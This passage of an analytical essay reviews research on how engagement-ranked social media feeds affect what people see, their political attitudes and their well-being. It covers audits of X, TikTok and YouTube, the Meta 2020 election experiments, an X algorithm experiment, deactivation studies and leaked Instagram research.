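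Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to control 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 written personas, with an age, a place of residence and a political outlook. GPT-4o read every post and decided whether the persona would like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The accounts divided their time between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

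Toxic posts made up a 39% larger share of the ranked feed, and political posts a 14% larger share. These are relative increases, so a toxic share of 5% would become about 7%. The share of right-leaning posts also rose, while the share of left-leaning posts did not rise significantly. For right-leaning personas, ranking reduced the share of left-leaning posts.

The accounts behaved more like people than older scripts did, but the resemblance was still weak. They were instructed to act on at least one post in five, far more often than real users do. They could not reply to posts, so they never sent the signal that Epstein and colleagues suspect most. The time they spent on a post depended on how long the model took to process it, so it gave the recommender no information about interest. The accounts logged just over 200,000 views in total, an average of only about 180 posts each in 24 days,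 so X had little data for learning each persona's taste.

Automated accounts also have no considered interests that a feed could fail to serve, so Morosini and colleagues' results cannot show whether users wanted the extra posts. The results are evidence about society's target if society wants less toxic content.

The largest recent audit of TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), reports 323 experiments with automated accounts that first watched videos favouring one party. Their earlier preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), puts the total at about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024, on accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election,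 study finds* gives the results from the published version. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side than Republican accounts did.

One of the researchers, Yasir Zaki, told PsyPost that differences in how people engage with the videos could not explain the skew. If he is right, the usual argument about engagement does not easily explain the result, because a ranking that followed only engagement would have treated the parties differently only where engagement differed. The skew isn't evidence that optimizing engagement caused it, though it may matter a great deal for elections.

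### The YouTube "rabbit hole"

Early research mostly seemed to support the well-known claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers, one suggestion at a time, to extremist videos. Of the seven studies of extremist content covered in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022), six implicated the recommender. But finding a path of recommendations from one video to another doesn't show that people follow it, or that they would have watched something milder without it.

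Even audits using automated accounts that follow recommendations have found only a slight shift toward the ideological extremes. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) scored videos from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right). As accounts followed recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts.

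In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded what 1,181 US participants watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them, using a browser extension the participants installed between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About another 9% watched only "alternative" channels, a milder category that includes Joe Rogan's. About half of the visits to both kinds of video came from outside YouTube, compared with about 41% for other videos.

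Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition, added to those above | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
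| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is very rare, but 3% of people within about four months is less so, especially on a platform with billions of users. The last two conditions also assume that subscribers seek out this content for themselves, so they exclude someone who discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed to it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) similarly notes that the subscription data do not rule out that recommendations first exposed viewers to such channels.

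*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts that copied real people to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's taste. The accounts were based on the viewing histories of 125 users from a large US panel, deliberately including many who watched far-right channels. For each user, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real user had chosen. The other three each followed a different simple rule, watching the top suggestion beside the video, a random suggestion from the same list, or a random video from the homepage.

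The accounts that relied on recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those the real user had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90.

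This is strong evidence against the idea that passively accepting YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 led to ever more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about what people would have watched without a recommender. The experiment compared blindly following suggestions with the choices of real users, who also saw YouTube's suggestions and were partly influenced by them.

The results also don't contradict the Twitter audit. A ranking could favour angry posts without favouring extreme channels, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not measure anger or ask users which videos they wanted. YouTube had also changed its ranking in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content, and said that watch time from such recommendations fell by 50%. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked this figure with behavioural data. If it is roughly right, the later audits tested a system that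 YouTube had already fixed, so their reassuring results don't show that the earlier system was harmless.

### Compared with what?

Every claim that an algorithm "amplifies" something needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a user follows an angry commentator who posts all day. Angry posts make up 40% of the chronological feed, because frequent posters take up more of it, and 25% of the ranked feed. The user would choose 10% if asked. Ranking reduces the share of angry posts by 15 percentage points compared with the chronological feed, but increases it by 15 points compared with what the user would choose.

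Something like this may explain why Twitter's own researchers found a slightly larger share of "marginally abusive" posts in chronological timelines, while Milli and colleagues found more hostility in ranked ones. The two studies also measured different things, and people in Twitter's test had used unranked timelines for years.

| Audit | Baseline | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, 2023 | Latest tweets from followed accounts | Ranking, and tweets from accounts the user does not follow |
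| Epstein and colleagues, 2024 | Other posts from followed accounts | Ranking alone |
| Morosini and colleagues, 2024 | "Following" feed of an automated account | Ranking, and posts from accounts that it does not follow |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023 | Videos a real user chose | The user's taste, and past recommendations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024 | Accounts trained on the other party's videos | Any difference in how TikTok treats the two sides, but not the effect of ranking itself |

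A chronological feed is a natural baseline because users can often switch to one, but an algorithm has influenced it too. People follow accounts that they first saw in a ranked feed, and those accounts may have learned to write what ranking rewards. Any such change in what people write affects both feeds, so the long-run effect on content could be larger than the measured one, as Milli and colleagues point out. The immediate effects on readers may also fade, and field experiments would be needed to test whether any last.

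Audits also go out of date quickly. By August 2026, X had boosted predicted replies for posts by friends. If arguments with strangers caused the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found in 2024, it should now be smaller. Repeating their audit would be a fairly cheap way to check.

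## Field experiments that switch a feed algorithm on or off

An audit can show that a ranking algorithm selects angrier posts, but not whether reading them for weeks changes people. To test that, researchers have to control which feed people use and survey them afterwards. Academics did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election and without X's cooperation in 2023.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

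Seventeen outside academics designed the Meta experiments with the company's researchers. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

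The best-known experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave a random group of participants a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the others kept the usual ranking. About 40,000 people volunteered through invitations in their feeds, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). They were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average US monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced time on the platform by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). The platforms' own tests also found that people use a ranked feed more. Some of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube.

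The change of feed also altered what people saw:

| Kind of post | Average share of Facebook feed | Change under chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change under chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, ranking gave people a smaller share of posts from untrustworthy sources but a larger share of uncivil ones. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to the time they spent on Facebook, the chronological group saw about a third more untrustworthy posts in total and less than half as many uncivil ones. This is mixed evidence for the selection claim, at least where the target is society's. A plausible explanation is that Facebook's formula penalized misinformation but rewarded comments, which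 rude posts attract. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most often. The experiment compared two complete feeds, so it can't separate these causes.

The chronological feed did not significantly change issue polarization, which concerns positions on policy, or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce both. The feed also had no significant effect on political knowledge or the other main attitudes.

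A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. The share of untrustworthy content fell by 30.6%, consistent with Facebook's internal research on reshares. But political news fell by more than half, because reshares had also carried a lot of reliable reporting. Participants also knew less about the news, and polarization did not change significantly. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5%, based on the figures in Iyer's summary.

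Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a narrower change over the same three months. Among 23,377 users, they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, Pages and groups on the user's own political side. These posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, so the amount of agreement was not the main thing attracting people to the site.

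None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The experiment could detect a change of about 0.02 SD in affective polarization, so a small sample can't explain the null result.

Politics may have been too small a part of Facebook for changes to the feed to matter much. The median user's feed was 6.9% political content and 6.7% news. Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil posts by about a tenth, or only 1.24 a day out of roughly 260 posts. Participants also heard about the election from television, friends and other websites. Joshua Tucker, who led the project with Talia Jomini Stroud, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that an experiment lasting two years, or one outside an election, might have produced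 different results.

### The emergency ranking measures

For part of the period these experiments covered, Facebook's ranked feed differed from its normal one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes during the experiment, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. The comparison group used whatever ranking Facebook was running, so the changes altered the baseline for judging the chronological feed.

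Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset on links and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election and recovered the following March. They argue that the emergency measures may explain much of the apparent benefit of ranking.

If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, ranking without them would have reduced it by roughly 22%, not 41%. Guess and colleagues' result means that for every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an equally long ranked feed contained about 59. Without the measures, the ranked figure would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78. The true correction could be smaller, since the election came almost six weeks into the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false stories after the vote may have hidden part of the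 measures' effect. The two studies also define "untrustworthy" differently, one by outside ratings of news outlets and the other by repeated reports against whoever posted the content.

The criticism is more serious for the null results on attitudes. For much of the experiment, the control group had a more cautious version of the feed than usual, so the comparison may understate the effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking.

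Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that, after the criticism, Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and that both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. An editor at *Science* decided that no correction was warranted but worried about how people would cite the paper before the 2024 election. The reply is a reasonable answer to any suspicion of interference, but it does not settle which algorithm the experiment tested, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

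### Switching the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiments all removed something that users already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested adding the ranked feed for people who had not been using it. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. Because they randomly assigned people within each group, they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

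| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events, combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
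| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low well-being | +0.03 SD (not significant) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The effect is large for a seven-week ranking experiment, although the 95% confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Republicans and independents seem to account for almost all of the effect, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

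The X and Meta results conflict less than they seem to, since neither experiment found an effect on affective polarization, even when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on. The results suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the other party are harder to change than opinions on current events. But a later experiment that reranked hostile partisan posts on X did change feelings about the other party.

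### Why switching off may change nothing

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues looked at whom people followed. Among users who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, because people did not unfollow accounts they had already found. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, even users' chronological "Following" feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the comparison group.

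An invented example shows how this could hide an algorithm's influence. Suppose political activists write 5% of the posts in Maria's chronological feed, and switching on the ranking raises that to 20%. Tom has used the ranked feed for years and has followed many of the activists it showed him, so they write 18% of the posts in his chronological feed. Switching off the ranking lowers his exposure only from 20% to 18%, so the algorithm appears to account for just 2 percentage points, even though it added 15 to Maria's feed.

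Attitudes can also outlast the posts that produced them. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare studies that withdraw a feature to asking long-time users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that Duolingo had taught them nothing. When a system's state depends on its history as well as its present inputs, this is called hysteresis. A null result from switching off a feed is therefore equally compatible with a large past effect and with no past effect.

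The X experiment provides fairly strong evidence that the asymmetry was real in that sample. Based on its published estimate and P value, switching the algorithm off could have moved views in a liberal direction by at most about 0.03 SD, a quarter of the shift from switching it on. The reason for the asymmetry is less certain. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. Many had presumably used X's ranked feed before opting out, so the experiment did not test first exposure.

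New follows are also unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion. For them to do so, the extra 3.7% of users who followed a conservative account would each have had to move by more than 3 standard deviations. Most of the shift probably came from reading the ranked feed itself. New follows could help the shift persist, but the experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for any user, so it did not measure how long new opinions last.

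The explanation is even weaker for Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Meta's users kept seeing the accounts they found most persuasive after the ranking was turned off. That may be true, but the users' attitudes did not change even though their feeds changed substantially. The best test would randomly assign new users to a feed before they follow anyone. Twitter assigned new accounts this way in the long-running experiment that began in 2016, but the published studies of it examine what people saw, not what they came to believe.

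### Whether the political shift is misspecification

A change in political opinion has at least three possible causes with different implications, so it does not by itself show that X was optimizing the wrong thing.

Engagement optimization is an obvious possible explanation for the shift toward more conservative positions. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and had about five times as many comments. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the shift a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the same formula might push opinion the other way in a country with different media.

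The owner's preferences could also explain the tilt. Elon Musk had controlled the company for more than six months, and journalists had already reported that staff boosted his posts. If he wanted a more conservative feed, the ranking worked as he intended and the problem is a conflict of interest. But Huszár and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians before Musk bought the company, so the tilt probably doesn't come entirely from him.

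The supply of posts may matter more than either side's treatment by the algorithm. These are the shares of posts from four kinds of account in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected:

| Type of account | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |

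Ranking cut news outlets on both sides by more than half and promoted activists on both sides. Posts from liberal users and outlets made up more of the news to begin with, so liberal content lost more. The conservative share of these four groups rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. If ranking had treated the two sides identically within each category, the share would still have risen to about 37.5%. By this rough calculation, about three quarters of the tilt could come from replacing journalists with activists, without any preference for conservatives. The calculation doesn't show why X demoted the news. News posts may draw fewer replies, or someone at X may have decided to show fewer of them.

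Researchers with access to X's engagement predictions could separate these causes by comparing the ranking of liberal and conservative posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, engagement could not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be engagement combined with what people were posting.

Even then, the result is misspecification only if the ranking missed some target. The company got more engagement, and the experiment showed no sign that it lost anything it wanted. Users' well-being did not change significantly, and nobody asked them whether they were glad to have seen the posts. The best case for misspecification is that the ranking missed what society wants. Many people would object to a ranking formula shifting opinion on a war as a side effect, whatever the direction, but someone who thinks the new opinions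 are better informed may not. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence politics, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of a badly chosen proxy. It also does not confirm the user-change claim, which would further require that the new opinions made users easier to engage.

### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while millions of others kept theirs. Like the platforms' own A/B tests, they miss any effect that reaches both groups.

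Suppose that without ranking, 10% of posts would be angry. Once a platform ranks everyone's feed, publishers learn what does well, and 20% of their posts are angry. The ranked feed selects from these posts, and 24% of the posts it shows are angry. An experiment that moves one user to a chronological feed finds a drop of 4 percentage points, from 24% to 20%. The full effect of ranking is 14 points, but the experiment misses the 10 points that come from publishers changing what they write.

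When the Meta results came out in 2023, the political scientist Kevin Munger wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* that he expected the effect of audience feedback on producers to be by far the largest. He gives no estimate, and the leaked Facebook documents contain little more than publishers' and parties' own accounts of how they adapted. The example shows only how large the missing part could be.

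Users with a chronological feed also see posts that their friends found through a ranked feed and shared, which makes the two groups more alike.

Some outcomes belong to a whole society and may change suddenly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few substations. The grid copes, so high demand looks harmless. If the experiment raises demand at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the comparison group, so the groups still don't differ. We don't know whether elections or riots work this way, and an experiment on individuals could not tell us.

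Studies that compare whole areas find more worrying results. They use uneven local access to the internet or social media to estimate effects, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a fairly consistent pattern of more hate crime, lower trust and more support for populists. These studies can capture some community-wide effects, but their estimates are valid only if whatever made access uneven had no other influence on politics. They also measure the arrival of the internet or social media as a whole, so they provide little evidence about ranking by engagement.

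Appeals to complexity can become a way to dismiss every inconvenient null result. The Meta experiments show that three months of a substantially different feed had little direct effect on its users' attitudes. Anyone who thinks Facebook's ranking polarized Americans now has to argue that the effect came earlier, took longer than three months, or came indirectly through publishers and other users.

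Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting connected groups of users together, so that friends receive the same version, and testing new features as well as removing old ones. A platform could go further and use different rankings in different regions, for example by dividing the 50 US states into two groups. This would capture effects that spread among neighbours and local publishers, but it would compare 50 states instead of thousands of people, which makes small effects very hard to detect. National newspapers and politicians would also still write for both groups.

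## Studies of whether users are better off

Most of the experiments so far measured what people saw, how much they used a platform, or what they believed about politics. These measures don't show whether users benefit from the time they spend, because people can use a platform heavily and benefit little.

Economists have tried to measure how much users benefit, separately from engagement, mainly by paying people to stop using a platform. Companies have also surveyed their users, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of the results public. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the whole product, including friends, notifications and advertising, not just how the feed is ranked.

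### Paying people to leave

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Deactivating freed about an hour a day for these users. They spent more time with friends and family, watched more television and knew less about the news. Their well-being, measured by survey questions, improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

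Yet the median participant had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks, which would normally be evidence that Facebook made people's lives better. This can be consistent with the survey result, because people may want news and invitations even if these don't improve their mood. But several weeks after the experiment, people who had left Facebook were still using it about a fifth less than the comparison group, though they were free to return. If they had been right about how much Facebook was worth to them, they would probably have gone back to using it as much as before.

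*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two later and much larger experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election as part of the same collaboration between academics and Meta that tested chronological feeds. A random 27% of participants received $150 for leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The control group received $25 for leaving for only the first week, so that both groups knew they were in a study about quitting. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

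In November, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state.

| Effect of deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional-state index | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Depression | −0.039 SD | −0.026 SD (not significant) |
| Anxiety | −0.028 SD (not significant) | −0.024 SD (not significant) |
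| Daily time on the deactivated app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No significant change |

The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is weaker. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests some would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

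Leaving Facebook and leaving Instagram both had small effects. On average, they are equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Facebook improved people's mood about 22% as much as the average psychological treatment in a review of 419 trials, and leaving Instagram about 15% as much. Some of the improvement could come from the money, since people who stayed away for six weeks earned $125 more. But some participants answered the survey two weeks after they regained their accounts, which may have diluted the effect.

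Seven earlier experiments, each lasting at least a week, found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD, and both extremes came from studies with about 150 people. The larger experiments suggest that very large effects are unlikely, at least for the average adult.

The average may hide larger effects in some groups. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD, while the effect was less than half as large in every other group. People over 35 gained the most from leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are best treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment. The finding about young women fits public worry about Instagram, but the study included nobody under 18.

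The participants were also unusual because they all had to be willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main sample. People who depend on Facebook to run a business or keep in touch with distant relatives would mostly have refused to leave at that price, and they are the ones most likely to suffer from leaving. The results may therefore overstate what the average user would gain.

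### Limits that people set for themselves

If people feel better after leaving but don't leave unless they are paid, they may lack self-control. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this explanation in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 US smartphone users that covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers gave a random group of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on these apps. Over 12 weeks, those with the tool used the apps for about 22 minutes (16%) less a day, although nobody paid them to cut down. This suggests that some participants had been using their phones more than they thought best, since otherwise they would have had no reason to restrict themselves.

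Another randomly assigned group earned money for reducing their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by almost an hour a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped it was still about 19 minutes a day lower than the comparison group's. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, and how much people use the apps today depends on how much they used them last month as well as how much they value them now.

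Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combine these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes. The estimate is higher than the 16% reduction because people are only partly aware of the problem and so set looser limits than they otherwise would.

This is direct evidence for the gap between the deliberate and impulsive selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. If the estimate is roughly right, a platform that counts all time spent as a benefit is wrong about nearly a third of it. The figure assumes that the deliberate self is the right judge of what is good for the person. That is usually reasonable, though people sometimes make plans that are too strict and then enjoy breaking them.

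The experiment doesn't show whether ranking causes the lapses, since people can also find it hard to stop using a chronological feed or a group chat. People spend more time on Facebook when its feed is ranked, but they may not be glad of the extra time. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to a ranked or chronological feed and giving both groups the same limit tool. If users with the ranked feed chose to cut back much more, the extra use would look like a lapse of self-control; otherwise, ranking would look more like an ordinary improvement in the product.

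### Products that users wish did not exist

Even a student with perfect self-control may use TikTok despite disliking it, because everyone else uses it and being the only one without it would be worse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this among more than 1,000 US college students. They asked how much money a student would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would pay, or need to receive, for other students to leave as well. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers might be carried out.

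| Average amount for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount that users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Amount that non-users would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The example of a student with the average answers for TikTok shows how the first two rows fit together. If a month in which nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to the student, a month in which everyone uses it, including the student, is worth −$28. A month in which everyone except the student uses it is worth $59 less, or −$87, so the student keeps using TikTok.

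Retention reflects the $59 that users would need to be paid to leave TikTok on their own, but not the $28 they would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included. Experiments that offer one person at a time the chance to leave have the same limitation. A company could therefore be making most of its users worse off even if they think clearly and choose to return every day.

The amounts depend on students correctly imagining a college without TikTok, which none of them had recently experienced. They may have misjudged it. Students expected to be worse off if they left alone, as did the Facebook users who wanted about $100 to leave, but people who actually left Facebook alone felt slightly better. If people overestimate how much they will miss a platform, the trap may be partly a result of that mistake. However, the experiments measured mood, and a question about anxiety might not capture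 what a student loses by missing every party invitation for a month.

A collective trap could also arise on a platform without engagement ranking, such as one that showed friends' posts in chronological order, if enough of a user's friends used it.

### What Instagram asked teenagers

Documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 made public Meta's own research on users' well-being. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes 19 of the studies. Several had samples far larger than academics usually get. In a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries, reported in February 2021, 48% of teenage girls and 33% of all respondents said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. The survey also found that 37% of the girls and 26% of all respondents said they often or always saw posts that made them feel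 worse about their bodies or appearance.

The most famous line in the leaked Meta documents, "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", comes from a 2019 survey of 22,410 people in six countries. Meta pointed out after the leak that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. Most of the others in that group said Instagram made no difference or helped. The affected group is therefore smaller than one in three of all teen girls, but it is still large.

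Asking people whether Instagram makes them feel worse can reveal what bothers them, but it is a poor way to measure cause and effect because they have to guess how they would feel without it. A girl may blame the app for unhappiness that has other causes, or may not realize that the app has slowly made her less confident. In another 2019 study, most teenagers said that Instagram was good for their mental health, but those dissatisfied with their lives reported more harm. This could mean that Instagram hurts vulnerable teenagers more, or that unhappy people view everything they use more negatively.

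Statistical adjustments do not reliably remove bias. Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, comparing heavy with light users or following the same people over time. The resulting estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Hiding the number of likes

Instagram ran an experiment on like counts, a feature that teenagers found stressful. "Project Daisy" hid the number of likes on other people's posts, but users could still see the counts on their own. From 14 November to 25 December 2019, the company tested it on 12% of Instagram's monthly users and surveyed a sample of users before, during and after the test.

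People with hidden like counts cared less about likes and compared their totals with other people's less often. Negative social comparison, which means feeling worse about oneself after looking at others, fell by 2% overall. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* describes this as a positive effect on teenagers' well-being. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that employees had told Zuckerberg they saw no change in overall measures of well-being.

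These accounts are compatible. Users were judging one feature when they said that hiding likes had helped them and others, while an overall well-being score also depends on school, sleep and family. A 2% reduction in one source of unhappiness would be hard to detect in that score.

The commercial effects were also small but easier to measure. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9 points), and ad clicks fell by 0.9%. Daily users and time spent fell slightly overall, but not significantly among teenagers. Users complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular and worth looking at.

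Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram but called the decision "a judgment call". A later document discussed blocking it because it missed commercial targets, including revenue. Meta released the feature in May 2021, 14 months later than first proposed, as an option that users had to switch on.

The measured benefit was slight and some users disliked the change, so it would be too simple to say that Meta chose revenue over children's mental health. But the episode shows how measurement can bias such a decision toward revenue, because a company can detect a 1% loss of revenue within six weeks, while a gain in well-being of similar importance may never reach statistical significance.

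Daisy changed what Instagram displayed under a post. Its limited benefit didn't require Instagram to choose different posts, so Daisy isn't evidence about ranking either.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by lawyers for US school districts, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to Meta documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

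The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped the research and did not disclose the result. One employee reportedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared staying silent about such findings to tobacco companies' silence about the harms of cigarettes. The plaintiffs add that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

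Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". According to the filing, Meta had internally blamed the negative findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

That objection has some merit. Participants in a deactivation study know they have quit Facebook, so the study cannot use a placebo. Those who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and report that they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having their control group quit for a week too, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out such an effect. If the objection were enough to dismiss Mercury, however, it would count against every deactivation study, and the natural response would have been to design a better study.

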